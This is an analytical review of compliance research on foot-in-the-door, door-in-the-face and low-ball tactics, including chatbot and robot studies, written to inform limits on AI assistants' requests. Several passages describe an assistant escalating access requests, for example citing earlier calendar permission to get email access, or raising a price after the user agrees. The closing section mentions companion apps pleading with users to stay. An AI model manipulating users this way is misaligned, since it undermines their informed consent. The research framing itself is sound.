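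Dolinski's main objection is that people hear many other requests in the days between the two. Self-perception theory implies that granting or refusing any of them can alter a person's self-image. To find out how many requests people hear, Dolinski had 12 students keep a diary for four days and another 12 send a text message after every request for three days. The diary keepers recorded 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. The students who sent messages recorded 11.8 a day and granted 62%. The requests ranged from questions about the time to requests for loans.

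At those rates, a resident of Palo Alto would have heard 130 to 165 other requests in the two weeks between the request for the small sign and the request for the large one, and refused 30 to 60 of them. Each refusal should have undone some of the change. Residents who had heard no small request from the researchers would also have granted dozens of favours to other people in that time. Dolinski writes that the theory treats participants as if researchers kept them in a freezer between requests. Twenty-four Polish students are a poor guide to Californian householders in the 1960s, but the objection holds even if the true number of requests was a tenth as large.

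Dolinski tries to repair the explanation by suggesting that people grant small favours almost automatically, without considering what this shows about them. They start thinking about it only when the harder target request arrives, and they may then recall a similar request that they granted freely. If so, unrelated favours in between should not weaken the effect. This account fits the 76% agreement rate among residents who heard two matching requests. It fits less well with the 47.4% rate among residents who had signed a petition on another subject, since a request to put up a safe-driving sign would not obviously remind them of that petition.

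The repair also implies that a reminder of the earlier agreement should strengthen the tactic. An assistant with a memory can easily give one. When it asks to read a user's email, it can mention that the user let it read their calendar last week.

### Wanting to be consistent

A related explanation is that people may dislike acting inconsistently, so a person who has helped once would feel inconsistent refusing, even if their self-image hasn't changed. In that case, foot-in-the-door should work mainly on people who care about consistency. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom tested this in 1995 by giving people a questionnaire that measures preference for consistency and telephoning them later. They first asked some of them to spend 60 seconds on three questions about television, then asked everyone to complete a 50-item questionnaire.

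| Preference for consistency | Agreed after the small request | Agreed when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33 of 50 (66%) | 27 of 54 (50%) |
| Low | 45 of 66 (68%) | 49 of 69 (71%) |

The small request raised agreement by 16 points among people who valued consistency and made no difference among the others. This fits the prediction, but the confidence interval for the 16-point difference runs from about −3 to 35, so the counts alone do not establish that the small request had an effect. The table also shows that people who cared little for consistency were more willing when asked directly, which the theory does not explain. The small request only brought people who valued consistency up to the same level.

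Psychologists think that children under seven rarely draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done. If self-perception or a wish for consistency explains foot-in-the-door, the technique should therefore have little effect on them. Eisenberg and colleagues gave children six coupons that they could exchange for toys and asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with attractive toys or sort coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request made no difference to five- and six-year-olds, but it may have made one at seven and eight and clearly did at ten and eleven.

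Robert Rittle thought that agreeing to a small request changes how people see helping rather than how they see themselves. In his experiment, some participants, on their way into the laboratory, helped a child who was struggling with a vending machine. They rated their own altruism about the same as other participants did, but were less inclined to think that helping a stranger could lead to trouble. An assistant's first request may work similarly. A user who grants access to one folder and sees nothing go wrong has learned something about the risk, and would be right to take that into account if the next request carries a similar risk.

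No single explanation accounts for all of these results, and there may not be one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identifies six processes that a small request can trigger: self-perception, consistency, commitment, conformity, attributions about the situation, and reactance, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. Some raise compliance and others lower it, so the same sequence can succeed, fail or backfire depending on which are stronger. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, likewise suggests that foot-in-the-door is two strategies with different mechanisms.

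### How large the effect is

Later experiments have seldom found effects nearly as large as those in Palo Alto. Beaman and colleagues (1983), Dillard and colleagues (1984), and Fern and colleagues (1986) each pooled the research. The average effects in this literature are small, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .1 to .2. Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

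In the soap experiment, 22% of people agreed when asked directly. From that baseline, a correlation of .1 means a rise of about 9 percentage points, and a correlation of .2 means a rise of about 19. Freedman and Fraser found a rise of 31. Even if the tactic raised agreement by 9 points everywhere, about one experiment in five with 36 people in each group would show a difference in the wrong direction by chance, and only about 13% would reach statistical significance. The many failures that Beaman and colleagues counted are therefore compatible both with a small but real effect and with Burger's view that the tactic works in some circumstances and backfires in others.

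The pooled results also support two features of the Palo Alto experiments that matter for a cap. Dolinski summarizes the reviews as showing that the time between the requests makes relatively little difference, and that the tactic works whether one person or two do the asking. The gap averaged 4.4 days in the studies that Beaman and colleagues reviewed. Making an assistant wait a day or two between requests would therefore probably do little against this tactic, although the same wait sharply reduced agreement when people had refused the earlier request.

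The most direct replication is *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020), which repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance had also dropped. Few people today would let half a dozen strange men into their home because of a phone call, and when almost everyone refuses a request, a tactic's effect is hard to detect. The results are therefore better evidence that this request has become outdated than that the tactic has stopped working.

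A more recent study, *Evaluation of Four Interventions Using Behavioral Economics Insights to Increase Demand* (2024), compared sign-up forms for voluntary medical circumcision, a measure against HIV, in a South African app called MoyaApp. Users who saw a form based on foot-in-the-door were significantly more likely to submit their details than users who saw the standard form. Two of the other designs did worse than the standard one. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and submitting details doesn't mean a user went on to have the operation. Still, the result is evidence that the tactic can work without a human voice or face.

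The tactic may work well for requests for personal information, which assistants make often. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig found in 1991 that people in a telephone survey were more willing to answer intrusive questions, such as ones about their income, after answering milder personal questions. Dolinski puts the gain in double digits.

A small favour can also work against the asker. Researchers who study campaigns worry about "slacktivism", in which people who have made a token gesture feel that they have done their share. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) compares this prediction with that of foot-in-the-door for people who wear a ribbon in support of blood donation. The research it reviews does not consistently find that the first act leads to further support. An asker who can measure responses will learn which small requests help and keep only those.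 A limit on requests should therefore allow for a larger effect than the average of published experiments, which include many sequences that a company would have dropped.

### Whether more steps add more compliance

If one small request helps, several might help more, and an assistant that works with someone every day has time to make several. In 1981 Goldman, Creason and McCall tested a "two-feet-in-the-door" procedure, which adds another request between the small one and the target request. *Disrupt Pique Technique* (Jacob, Guéguen and colleagues, 2024) lists this experiment and two later ones, from 2000 and 2016, in which two preliminary requests produced more compliance than one. Goldman and colleagues thought that granting two requests changes people's view of themselves more than granting one. But an extra request also makes the conversation longer, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge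 that this could explain the earlier results.

An American study of HIV prevention followed people through a series of this kind. Reading a brochure made them more likely to watch a ten-minute video, and watching the video made them more likely to take part in a counselling session. These results alone don't show that the whole series brought more people to counselling than a direct invitation would have, because some people drop out at each stage.

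*Repeating “Yes” in a First Request and Compliance with a Later Request* (Guéguen, Joule and colleagues, 2013) reports a French experiment in which a young woman approached 90 men in the street and asked them to take home a 45-question survey about food. She first asked 60 of them to answer a short survey of eight questions about odd jobs in the home. Half of these men heard questions that almost everyone answers with a yes, such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit. The rest heard questions that almost everyone answers with a no, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water-heater. The short survey was a single request, although the experiment can look like evidence for a much longer series.

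| Before the request about the food survey | Agreed to take it |
|---|---|
| Eight questions with the answer "yes" | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Eight questions with the answer "no" | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Nothing | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The men who said yes eight times had granted only one request, to answer a short survey, and each "yes" was just a true answer to a question in it. The rise from 30% to 60% is ordinary foot-in-the-door. Only the further rise to 83% could come from the repeated yeses, and its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 45 points. Even that rise could have another cause, since a man who has just listed eight jobs he has done around the house may feel more capable and better disposed than one who has listed eight he has not done. Dolinski also points out that no group was asked neutral questions, such as what time they went to bed, so nobody can tell whether the yeses raised compliance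 or the noes lowered it.

Guéguen and colleagues do not report how many men declined the short survey. If they left those men out of the count, both survey groups would look more compliant than they were. Guéguen also worked on one of the three experiments with two preliminary requests, and on the article that lists them, so the publications on longer series of requests are not all independent evidence.

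The best-known long sequence of escalating requests comes from Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience in the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to punish another person's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. The shocks began at 15 volts and rose through 30 switches to 450. In 1981 Stephen Gilbert proposed that the gradual increase helped explain why so many people went on to the end. A participant who has just given 15 volts has little reason to refuse 30, and the same is true at each later switch. Gilbert asked what would have happened if the experimenter had begun with a severe shock.

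*Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2017) reported that no experiment had yet demonstrated the foot-in-the-door explanation of Milgram's results. *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2020) then tested this explanation, Gilbert's hypothesis, in two studies, and neither seems to have supported it. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure, and 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. This result shows how far people will go along a graded series, but it can't show what the steps contributed, because every participant in the experiment faced the same ten.

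Milgram's own data have the same limitation. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of his experiment with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went on to 450 volts. The rate varied widely between versions although the shocks rose gradually in all of them, so the gradual rise cannot explain the differences. Eight other factors explained them, including how directive the experimenter was and how far away he stood. In another analysis, which Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of 55% completed the series in versions where participants had to confront the experimenter to stop, compared with 11% in the others. Small steps may still have helped, but they were not enough for most people to finish when they could stop without a confrontation.

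Seeing someone else back out can also make people less likely to agree to a further request. In *Behavioural conversion in a compliance paradigm*, almost everyone agreed to skip lunch and then to skip dinner and the next day's breakfast. Fewer agreed to skip the two later meals if they had watched another person, secretly working with the researchers, agree to skip lunch and then back out. Seeing someone refuse from the start did not have this effect.

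Experiments have therefore shown some advantage for two preliminary requests over one, but have not shown that a fourth or a tenth request adds anything further. They also have not separated the number of steps from step size, which is how much more one request asks for than the one before it. When the target request stays the same, each added request makes the steps smaller, so a longer series could work better because people have agreed more times or because the steps are smaller. If smaller steps are what help, a tight cap on requests would make the tactic somewhat less effective by forcing the asker to take larger steps. The tactic would still work, since in Palo Alto the visitors went directly from a three-inch sign to one that hid the house, and three quarters of the residents agreed.

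## Changing the request after an answer: door-in-the-face and low-ball

An asker limited to two requests can choose the second based on the answer to the first. In door-in-the-face, the asker follows a refusal with a smaller request. In low-ball, the asker gets a yes and then makes the terms worse. The person may take the new terms as a correction to the first request, but a cap on requests would need to count them as a second one.

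### Two years of volunteering or two hours at the zoo

*Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975) reports the experiments that made door-in-the-face well known. The researchers asked students to spend two hours taking a group of young delinquents to the zoo. Among students who heard only this request, 16.7% agreed. The researchers first asked a second group to act as a kind of big brother or sister to a young person in a detention home for two hours a week over at least two years. After these students turned that down, the researchers asked about the zoo, and half of them agreed. A third group heard both jobs described and could choose either, and 25% agreed to the zoo trip.

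Twelve of 24 students agreed after refusing the larger request, compared with 4 of the 24 who were asked directly. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 58.

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, tested whether the tactic still works in another country. They repeated a companion experiment from 1975 that used the same two requests and included the side condition with two equally large outings. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Genschow explains that earlier replication projects had concentrated on findings from the previous 10 to 20 years, perhaps because the older experiments take so much work to stage. For this one, the researchers approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. Extracts from the article posted on Hypothesis (2021), a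 website for annotating texts, list the new rates beside those from 1975.

| Before the request for the zoo trip | Agreed in 1975 | Agreed in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| A request of equal size | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Nothing | 33.3% | 37.9% |

In the Cologne replication, making the larger request first raised agreement by 13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 26. The 1975 companion experiment found a 21-point gain, but it had only 24 people in each group, so the gain could have been due to chance. The replication is therefore better evidence, and it suggests a smaller effect.

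Genschow and colleagues left out anyone who accepted the two-year commitment. Those people were presumably the most willing, and the comparison group still contained people like them, so leaving them out probably makes the tactic look slightly weaker than it is. The sample is also narrow, as the participants were students, mostly women, who had been willing to stop and talk.

### Saying yes and turning up

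The average effect of door-in-the-face is close to that of foot-in-the-door in pooled results. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), from the University at Buffalo, reports a correlation of .14 for verbal compliance (saying yes) across 89 comparisons and .08 for behavioural compliance (acting on it) across 53. An earlier review by Feeley, Anker and Aloe, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), found a verbal effect of .126 across 78 comparisons and a behavioural effect of .052 across 39, which was not statistically significant. Verbal effects have stayed about the same over the decades, but behavioural effects have grown, which may explain the newer review's higher behavioural figure.

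Donovan (2012), in *‘Door-in-the-face’ strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance*, concluded that the tactic gets people to promise a donation but not to give the money. The correlations alone do not show that these promises are less likely to be kept than usual. Suppose 30% of people say yes to a direct request and half of them keep their word, so 15% act. A correlation of .14 then means that between 43% and 44% say yes after the larger request. If half of them also keep their word, almost 22% act, and the correlation for behaviour is only about .09. That is close to the .08 in the newer review, even though the example assumes that people who agree after door-in-the-face are as reliable as anyone else.

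An early experiment by Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), reported in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, measured both agreement and follow-through. They telephoned students and asked them to volunteer for a single two-hour session at a mental health agency. Of the 21 students who heard only this request, six agreed and three of those six kept an appointment with the programme's director. Of another 17 who had first refused to volunteer for two hours a week over two years, 13 agreed to the single session and 11 came to the appointment. The groups are too small to establish that door-in-the-face makes people more reliable, but the 11 who came clearly did more than say yes to end the call.

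The type of request also seems to matter. In the 50-year review, door-in-the-face had a larger effect on behaviour when askers wanted money than when they wanted volunteers. People can often give money on the spot, but someone who agrees to volunteer for an afternoon may have days to change their mind. Most software permissions can also be granted on the spot.

### Four explanations and two awkward facts

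Cialdini and colleagues explained door-in-the-face by reciprocal concession. An asker who comes down from two years to two hours appears to have given something up, and the other person feels obliged to return the favour by giving way too. A simpler explanation is that two hours seem short by contrast to someone who has just thought about two years. Dolinski describes a colleague whose estate agent priced his flat far too high and then showed it to buyers, apparently to make the next flat look like a bargain.

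Daniel O'Keefe and Marianne Figge proposed in 1997 that people feel guilty about refusing a good cause and grant the smaller request to relieve the guilt. Mark Pendleton and Daniel Batson had suggested in 1979 that people worry about how a refusal makes them look, which psychologists call a concern with self-presentation.

Any explanation of door-in-the-face has to account for the effect of a delay between the requests. In 1975 Arnie Cann, Steven Sherman and Roy Elkes telephoned people on behalf of a road safety organisation and asked them to stand on a pavement for two hours counting cars. Almost everyone refused. The caller then asked them to hand out 15 brochures to friends, either in the same call or in another call 7 to 10 days later. Nearly 90% agreed in the same call, compared with 50% in the later call and 62% of people who were asked only about the brochures. The delay removed the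 advantage of making the larger request first, but the delayed request may have done no worse than a direct one, because the difference between 50% and 62% was not statistically significant.

Reviews agree that door-in-the-face works better when the second request follows soon after the first, though the evidence is less firm than one experiment makes it look. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, the 1984 review by Dillard and colleagues, found the technique effective only when the delay was brief. In the 2012 review, experiments with more than a day between the requests showed no advantage over asking directly, but the difference between those experiments and the ones without a delay was not statistically significant.

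The effect also disappears when somebody else makes the smaller request. Cialdini and colleagues found this in another of their 1975 experiments. The survey experiment in *To comply or not comply*, in which a different organisation made the second call, also found no gain. Each explanation fits one of these facts better than the other.

| Explanation | Why would a delay remove the effect? | Why would a new asker remove it? |
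|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal concession | Hard to explain, since people return favours years later | The new asker has given nothing up |
| Contrast | The large request fades from memory | Hard to explain, unless people compare only related requests |
| Guilt | Guilt fades | Hard to explain, since helping anyone should relieve it |
| Self-presentation | Hard to explain if the asker still remembers the refusal | The new asker doesn't know about the refusal |

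Supporters of each explanation can answer the objection to it. For example, a concession may work only if the person sees it as one, and a call a week later may seem like a new request instead of a retreat from the old one. These answers are plausible, but they make the explanations harder to tell apart.

Miller and colleagues tried to separate concession from contrast by adding two more groups to their telephone experiment. Both heard about two jobs that would each take two hours. For one group, the caller said that the second job was less advantageous to the caller but just as important to the programme, which made the second request a sacrifice by the caller. Eight of 20 students agreed, not reliably more than the six of 21 who agreed when asked directly. For the other group, the caller said that the second job was easier to do, and 15 of 19 agreed. Offering an easier job was therefore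 enough to increase agreement, but a sacrifice by the caller was not.

That result favours contrast, but the comparison group had not heard that the job was easy, so some students may have agreed only because they were told it was. Contrast also does not easily explain the 1975 group who could choose between the zoo and the detention home, because they knew about the larger job and only 25% agreed to the zoo. Miller and colleagues reply that people may have to consider the large request on its own and refuse it before the smaller one comes as a relief.

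If either concession or contrast drives the effect, a bigger drop between the requests should produce more agreement. Reviews in 1986 and 1998 found no such relationship, but Feeley, Fico and colleagues (2017) did in *Is the Door-in-the-Face a Concession?*. Across the 25 comparisons where they could express the drop as a percentage, its size had a correlation of .35 with the size of the effect. They found stronger correlations, .55 and .68, in two smaller sets of experiments, using students' ratings of how large the concession was. The confidence interval for the .35 correlation runs from about −.05 to .65, so the evidence is still thin. Feeley and colleagues interpret the relationship as support for reciprocal concession, although contrast predicts it too.

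Matthew Abrahams and Robert Bell found no effect of the size of the drop in one 1994 experiment. A person in a laboratory waiting room, secretly working with the researchers, asked participants to spend either 30 or 10 hours helping to organise a march for people with AIDS, and then asked them to sponsor it. About 66% agreed to sponsor the march after refusing to help organise it, compared with 26% of people asked only to sponsor it. It made no difference whether they had refused 30 hours or 10.

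In 2008, Lohyd Terrier and Robert Joule found that the tactic works less well if the asker says that a refusal would be quite understandable. This gives the guilt explanation some support, because the remark should reduce guilt, but it should also reduce any worry about making a bad impression. Cialdini and others failed in 1991 to reproduce Pendleton and Batson's evidence that this worry explains the tactic. Dolinski suspects that several of these processes work together and that different ones dominate in different situations.

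Someone setting a limit on requests doesn't need to know why door-in-the-face works. An asker who has to wait a week after a refusal before asking for less will probably lose the advantage either way, so a rule about timing makes the technique unusually easy to prevent.

### When a large first request backfires

Door-in-the-face can lower agreement when people feel they ought to refuse even the smaller request. In 2002 Magdalena Paska asked drivers in a supermarket car park to sign a petition to remove the parking spaces for disabled people. When she asked directly, 37.5% signed. She first asked other drivers to help collect signatures, and all of them refused. When she then asked them to sign, 12.5% did. In a second experiment, a third of the students who were asked directly signed a petition against using public money to support homeless people, but none of those who had first refused to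 join a protest on the subject signed.

A likely reason is that the large request made people think about the cause. A driver may sign a petition without considering what it means for disabled people, but someone who has to imagine asking strangers to sign it will probably consider that, and then find it harder to sign. The reciprocal concession explanation would need an exception for these cases, because the asker made the same kind of retreat as in the zoo experiment.

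The 1984 review found that both door-in-the-face and foot-in-the-door worked only for causes that benefit others. Guilt could explain this, since few people feel guilty about refusing to buy something. But experimenters have since used door-in-the-face to sell home-made cheese and to collect for charity over the internet, so the tactic can work for commercial requests and without a human voice. It did badly when Boster and colleagues asked passers-by to watch a bicycle. UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports that the tactic could backfire among people whose thinking is less concrete.

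### Agreeing first and learning the price later

Psychologists took the low-ball technique from car sales. Cialdini and three colleagues noticed that American salesmen would win a customer's agreement with an exceptionally good price and then give a reason why they couldn't honour it. The customer, who by then wanted that particular car, often bought it anyway.

In 1978 the researchers tested the same tactic on students, using an early start instead of a higher price. They told one group from the outset that a psychology experiment would begin at 7 a.m. They asked the other group only whether they would take part, and mentioned the time after they had agreed. Both groups could still refuse once they knew the time. Of the students who learned the time later, 56% agreed to the 7 a.m. start, compared with 31% of those told at the outset.

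Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, report that 18 of 34 people (53%) came to the laboratory after the low-ball, against 7 of 29 (24%) after the direct request. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 52 points, so its size is uncertain. The percentages who agreed imply that 19 people promised to come after the low-ball, and all but one of them did.

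Burger and Caputo combined 19 low-ball experiments from academic journals. After a low-ball, 53.7% of people agreed, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full request at the start, a difference of 21 points. The correlation is .21 and the odds ratio is 2.41, although the share who agreed was only about two thirds higher. The individual experiments include 20 more people in each group than the printed totals, but correcting the totals changes the rates only to 52.6% and 31.8%.

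Pooling all participants gives large experiments more weight, and some experiments had far more people in one group than in the other. Weighting each experiment equally gives an average gain of 22 points, so the pooling method makes little difference. Individual results vary widely. In a French experiment with smokers, 48 of 64 agreed after a low-ball, compared with 1 of 24 when asked directly. In an American experiment on buyers, 1 of 20 agreed after a low-ball, compared with 4 of 20 without it. In a 1991 experiment on telephone surveys about sensitive topics, which is closer to what an assistant might ask for, the low-ball raised agreement from 47% to 70%.

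Burger and Caputo searched only published articles. Journals tend to publish successful experiments more readily than failures, which would make the average look too high. In *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023) reviewed a similar tactic, in which the asker adds "but you are free to refuse". They found only seven experiments with a low risk of bias, and when they pooled those seven, the effect disappeared. The same may not happen to low-ball, but 21 points is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

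### What holds people to a worse deal

People might keep an agreement after its terms get worse because they feel committed to the action, because they feel committed to the person who asked, or because backing out would make them look mean or insincere. Burger and Caputo think all three contribute.

Commitment seems to require a free choice. Cialdini and his colleagues offered students two experiments and said that the slightly less attractive one was worth twice the course credit. Most chose it. The researchers then said they had made a mistake and both were worth the same, but 61% still stuck with the less attractive experiment, compared with 31% who chose it when they knew the true terms from the start. The low-ball was less effective when the researchers had pushed students hard towards that choice at the beginning, with only 41% staying with it.

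In 1981, Jerry Burger and Richard Petty tested whether people feel committed to the action or to the person who asked. They offered students credit for taking part in an experiment, then told them there would be no credit and asked again. Among students who had accepted the original offer, 11 of 13 still agreed when the same researcher asked again, but only 3 of 14 did when a different researcher asked. Counting students who had refused the original offer, 55% agreed with the same researcher asking and 15% with a new one, compared with 20% of students who were told from the start that there was no credit. If the students had felt committed to the action, they should still have agreed when a different researcher asked.

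They also found that a promise has a stronger effect while it is still unfulfilled. A man asked students to hang up a poster for a charity. He gave some of them the poster and told others that he had just run out but would have more shortly. When he or someone else asked for volunteers for that evening 10 to 15 minutes later, agreement rose only among students still waiting for a poster, and only if the same man asked. Foot-in-the-door, by contrast, seems to work better once people have carried out the small request. With low-ball, people apparently feel that they owe the asker something until they carry out the original request.

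The low-ball also works better when people say yes aloud. In two experiments by Burger and Cornelius (2003), the usual low-ball raised agreement from 16% to 40% and from 42% to 78%. When the asker interrupted people before they could answer the first request and then told them the worse terms, they agreed significantly less often than people who had said yes. According to Macmillan, a worse offer made before the person has agreed lowers compliance, because the original offer only makes the new one look bad. If a click works like a spoken yes, raising an advertised price would therefore work better as a low-ball after the customer clicks "Buy" than before.

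Whether low-balling works can depend on an apology. In 2002 Konrad Maj had a bookshop employee offer students some course materials for $15 at the start of a class, and interested students put their names on a list. At the end of the class, the employee returned and said the price was really $20. When he apologised sincerely and explained that he had confused two sets of materials, 62.5% bought them. When he merely stated the new price, just under 25% did, compared with about 34% of students who had heard $20 from the start. All the students had the chance to cancel. Dolinski thinks that people find it hard to break off contact with someone who treats them politely. The apology may also have made the mistake believable, while the bare announcement looked like a trick. Either way, requiring an AI to be courteous would not prevent low-balling and might make it more effective.

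The asker can even withdraw the original offer. French researchers, who call this variation the lure, promised students 30 francs for an interesting experiment on emotions. When the students arrived, the researchers told them it was cancelled and offered them an unpaid experiment on memory instead. Three times as many agreed as in a group who had heard only about the memory experiment.

### How much worse the terms can get

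In 1989, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev tested low-ball requests with price increases of different sizes. They asked a comparison group to give $2 to the American Cancer Society. They asked other people for 50 cents, $1 or $1.50, then asked those who agreed to raise their total to $2, with the extra money going to a special cancer programme.

| First request | Additional request | Increase over the first request | Gave $2 in total |
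|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | None | None | 10 of 38 (26.3%) |
| $1.50 | 50 cents | One third | 15 of 37 (40.5%) |
| $1 | $1 | Double | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 50 cents | $1.50 | Four times | 4 of 37 (10.8%) |

When the final price was one third higher than the first, the share of people who gave $2 was 14 points higher than in the comparison group. The share was 7 points lower when the price doubled and about 15 points lower when it quadrupled. Each of these differences could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the 14-point rise runs from about −7 to 35. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 30-point difference between the smallest and largest increases, which has an interval from about 11 to 48. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small steps work better than large ones, but weaker evidence that a small step works better than asking for the whole amount from the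 start.

These figures count only people who gave the full $2, so they do not show how much money each approach raised. A charity that started at 50 cents could lose most of its $2 donors and still collect many 50-cent gifts. The extra money was also for a separate programme, so the sequence was partly a foot-in-the-door. That overlap is useful to someone designing a limit, because an assistant could present the same increase as either a correction to an old request or a new request.

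Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern in other experiments that used amounts of money or numbers of questions. When the final request was at least 50% larger than the first, 27.6% of people agreed, compared with 35.5% of those asked directly. When the increase was smaller, 60.3% agreed, compared with 47.6%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the figures for smaller increases come from only two experiments, including the cancer experiment. Maj's bookshop experiment fits the pattern, since $20 is one third more than $15, although the increase worked only with an apology.

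In one experiment, by contrast, 53% of people agreed to answer 75 mathematics questions when researchers first asked for 25 and then raised the number, compared with 37% of people asked for 75 at the start. The same study found the opposite when the number rose from three to ten, with 60% agreeing, compared with 73% of people asked for ten at the start. The final number was at least three times the first in both cases, so the ratio alone cannot explain the difference. There is also no way to tell whether a 7 a.m. start is a large or small increase over an experiment at an unspecified time.

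Burger and Caputo suggest that people judge the second price against the first, so a slightly higher price still seems acceptable but a much higher one does not. Someone who agrees to buy a $5 raffle ticket and then hears that it costs $15 may also suspect a trick and refuse out of irritation. No experiment has tested these explanations directly.

The result seems at odds with foot-in-the-door, which worked in Palo Alto even with a very large step. Perhaps people judge a new request on its own merits but compare a revised price with the one they have already accepted. If so, a limit on step size should work against foot-in-the-door by ruling out large jumps, but would still allow the small increases with which low-ball works best.

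### How timing and the asker affect the three tactics

In 1983, Alice Tybout, Brian Sternthal and Bobby Calder proposed that someone considering a second request can think about their own earlier answer or about what the asker is doing, and that a delay makes the asker's behaviour less noticeable. In foot-in-the-door, having agreed to a small request favours agreeing again, but the asker's growing demands favour refusing. A delay should therefore help the technique by making those demands less noticeable. In door-in-the-face, having refused a large request favours refusing again, but the asker's retreat to a smaller one favours agreeing, so a delay should harm the technique.

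Dolinski's dormitory experiment supports this, although its two favours were about equally large. Waiting two or three days before the second request reduced agreement among students who had refused the first favour, but increased it among those who had granted it. Of the students who had granted the first favour, 74 of 97 (76%) granted the second after the delay, compared with 59 of 98 (60%) who were asked immediately. The confidence interval for that 16-point rise is about 3 to 29 points. A cooling-off period for every request would therefore protect people who had said no, but could make people who had said yes more likely to agree again.

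Changing the asker does not seem to weaken foot-in-the-door much. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied the delay and the asker, and the small request raised agreement in three of the four combinations. Low-ball depends heavily on the same person returning with the new terms, but the effect of long delays is largely unknown. The new terms usually come within minutes or at the end of a class, and the experiments do not show whether people would still accept them after a night to think.

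| | Foot-in-the-door | Door-in-the-face | Low-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | Two | Two | Two, though the second can look like a correction |
| Does a delay weaken it? | Little, and a delay may help | Yes, probably within days | Unknown beyond short delays |
| Does a new asker weaken it? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Best step size | Unknown, but a very large increase has worked | Perhaps a large drop, though reviews disagree | A small increase, such as one third; doubling the price may backfire |

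## How AI systems ask, and what the evidence on them shows

In nearly all the experiments so far, a person did the asking. Door-in-the-face and low-ball lost their advantage when someone else made the second request, which suggests that people were responding to the asker as well as to the request. They may feel they owe less to software. Researchers have tested the classic tactics with software as the asker only a few times, mostly before today's language models existed. The evidence is much better on companion apps that plead with users to stay, and on coding agents that ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

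### A bank's chatbot and a robot in the street

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2021), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the foot-in-the-door technique with a bank's chatbot. Participants asked it whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation from one to five stars. It then asked everyone to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. The human-like version called itself Alex, used the word "I", asked how the person was and responded to the answer.

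| Chatbot's manner | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed after giving a star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 77% |
| Human-like | 84% | 95% |

Asking for a star rating first raised agreement to the questionnaire by 14 percentage points with the plain chatbot and 11 with the human-like one. But the researchers excluded 22 people who declined to give a rating, and including them could erase the effect. If the groups started out equal in size and all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, about 64% of the people asked for a rating first would have agreed to it, compared with about 74% of those asked directly. With equal groups, the tactic raises agreement only if more than about eight of the 22 would have said yes. In the Palo Alto soap experiment, nobody who refused the small request later accepted the large one.

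The researchers also dropped 97 people who failed check questions. One question asked whether the chatbot had requested feedback twice, so they excluded some people who had not noticed the tactic. The effect of the human-like manner is larger and does not depend on the 22 refusers. Both results concern only whether people said they would comply, because the conversation ended as soon as they answered.

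Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, tested door-in-the-face with a humanoid robot in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany. Following a fixed script, the robot asked 53 passers-by to help international students for two hours a week over two years. If they refused, it asked them to help at a single two-hour event instead. It asked another 49 people only to help at the single event.

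Almost everyone was supposed to refuse the large request, but 13 of the 53 people who heard it accepted. Another nine agreed to the smaller request, a single event, so 22 of 53 (42%) agreed to something, compared with 25 of 49 (51%) who heard only the smaller request. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −29 to 10 percentage points, so a modest gain is still possible. If the researchers had excluded the 13 people who accepted the large request, as earlier experiments did, the agreement rate for this group would have been only 22.5%, and the tactic would have seemed to backfire badly.

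In the versions with human askers, at most about 8% of people accepted the two-year commitment. The robot asked people to say yes if they could imagine helping "in principle", and some may have been playing along with a demonstration. Such easy agreement undermines door-in-the-face, which depends on people refusing the first request.

Büttner and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lee and Liang in which foot-in-the-door had a strong effect when a robot used it, regardless of how credible the robot seemed. Foot-in-the-door may transfer to software more easily than door-in-the-face, since it also works when someone else makes the second request. But people sometimes return favours to machines. In an experiment by B. J. Fogg with 76 participants, people were more willing to spend time helping a computer that had been useful to them earlier.

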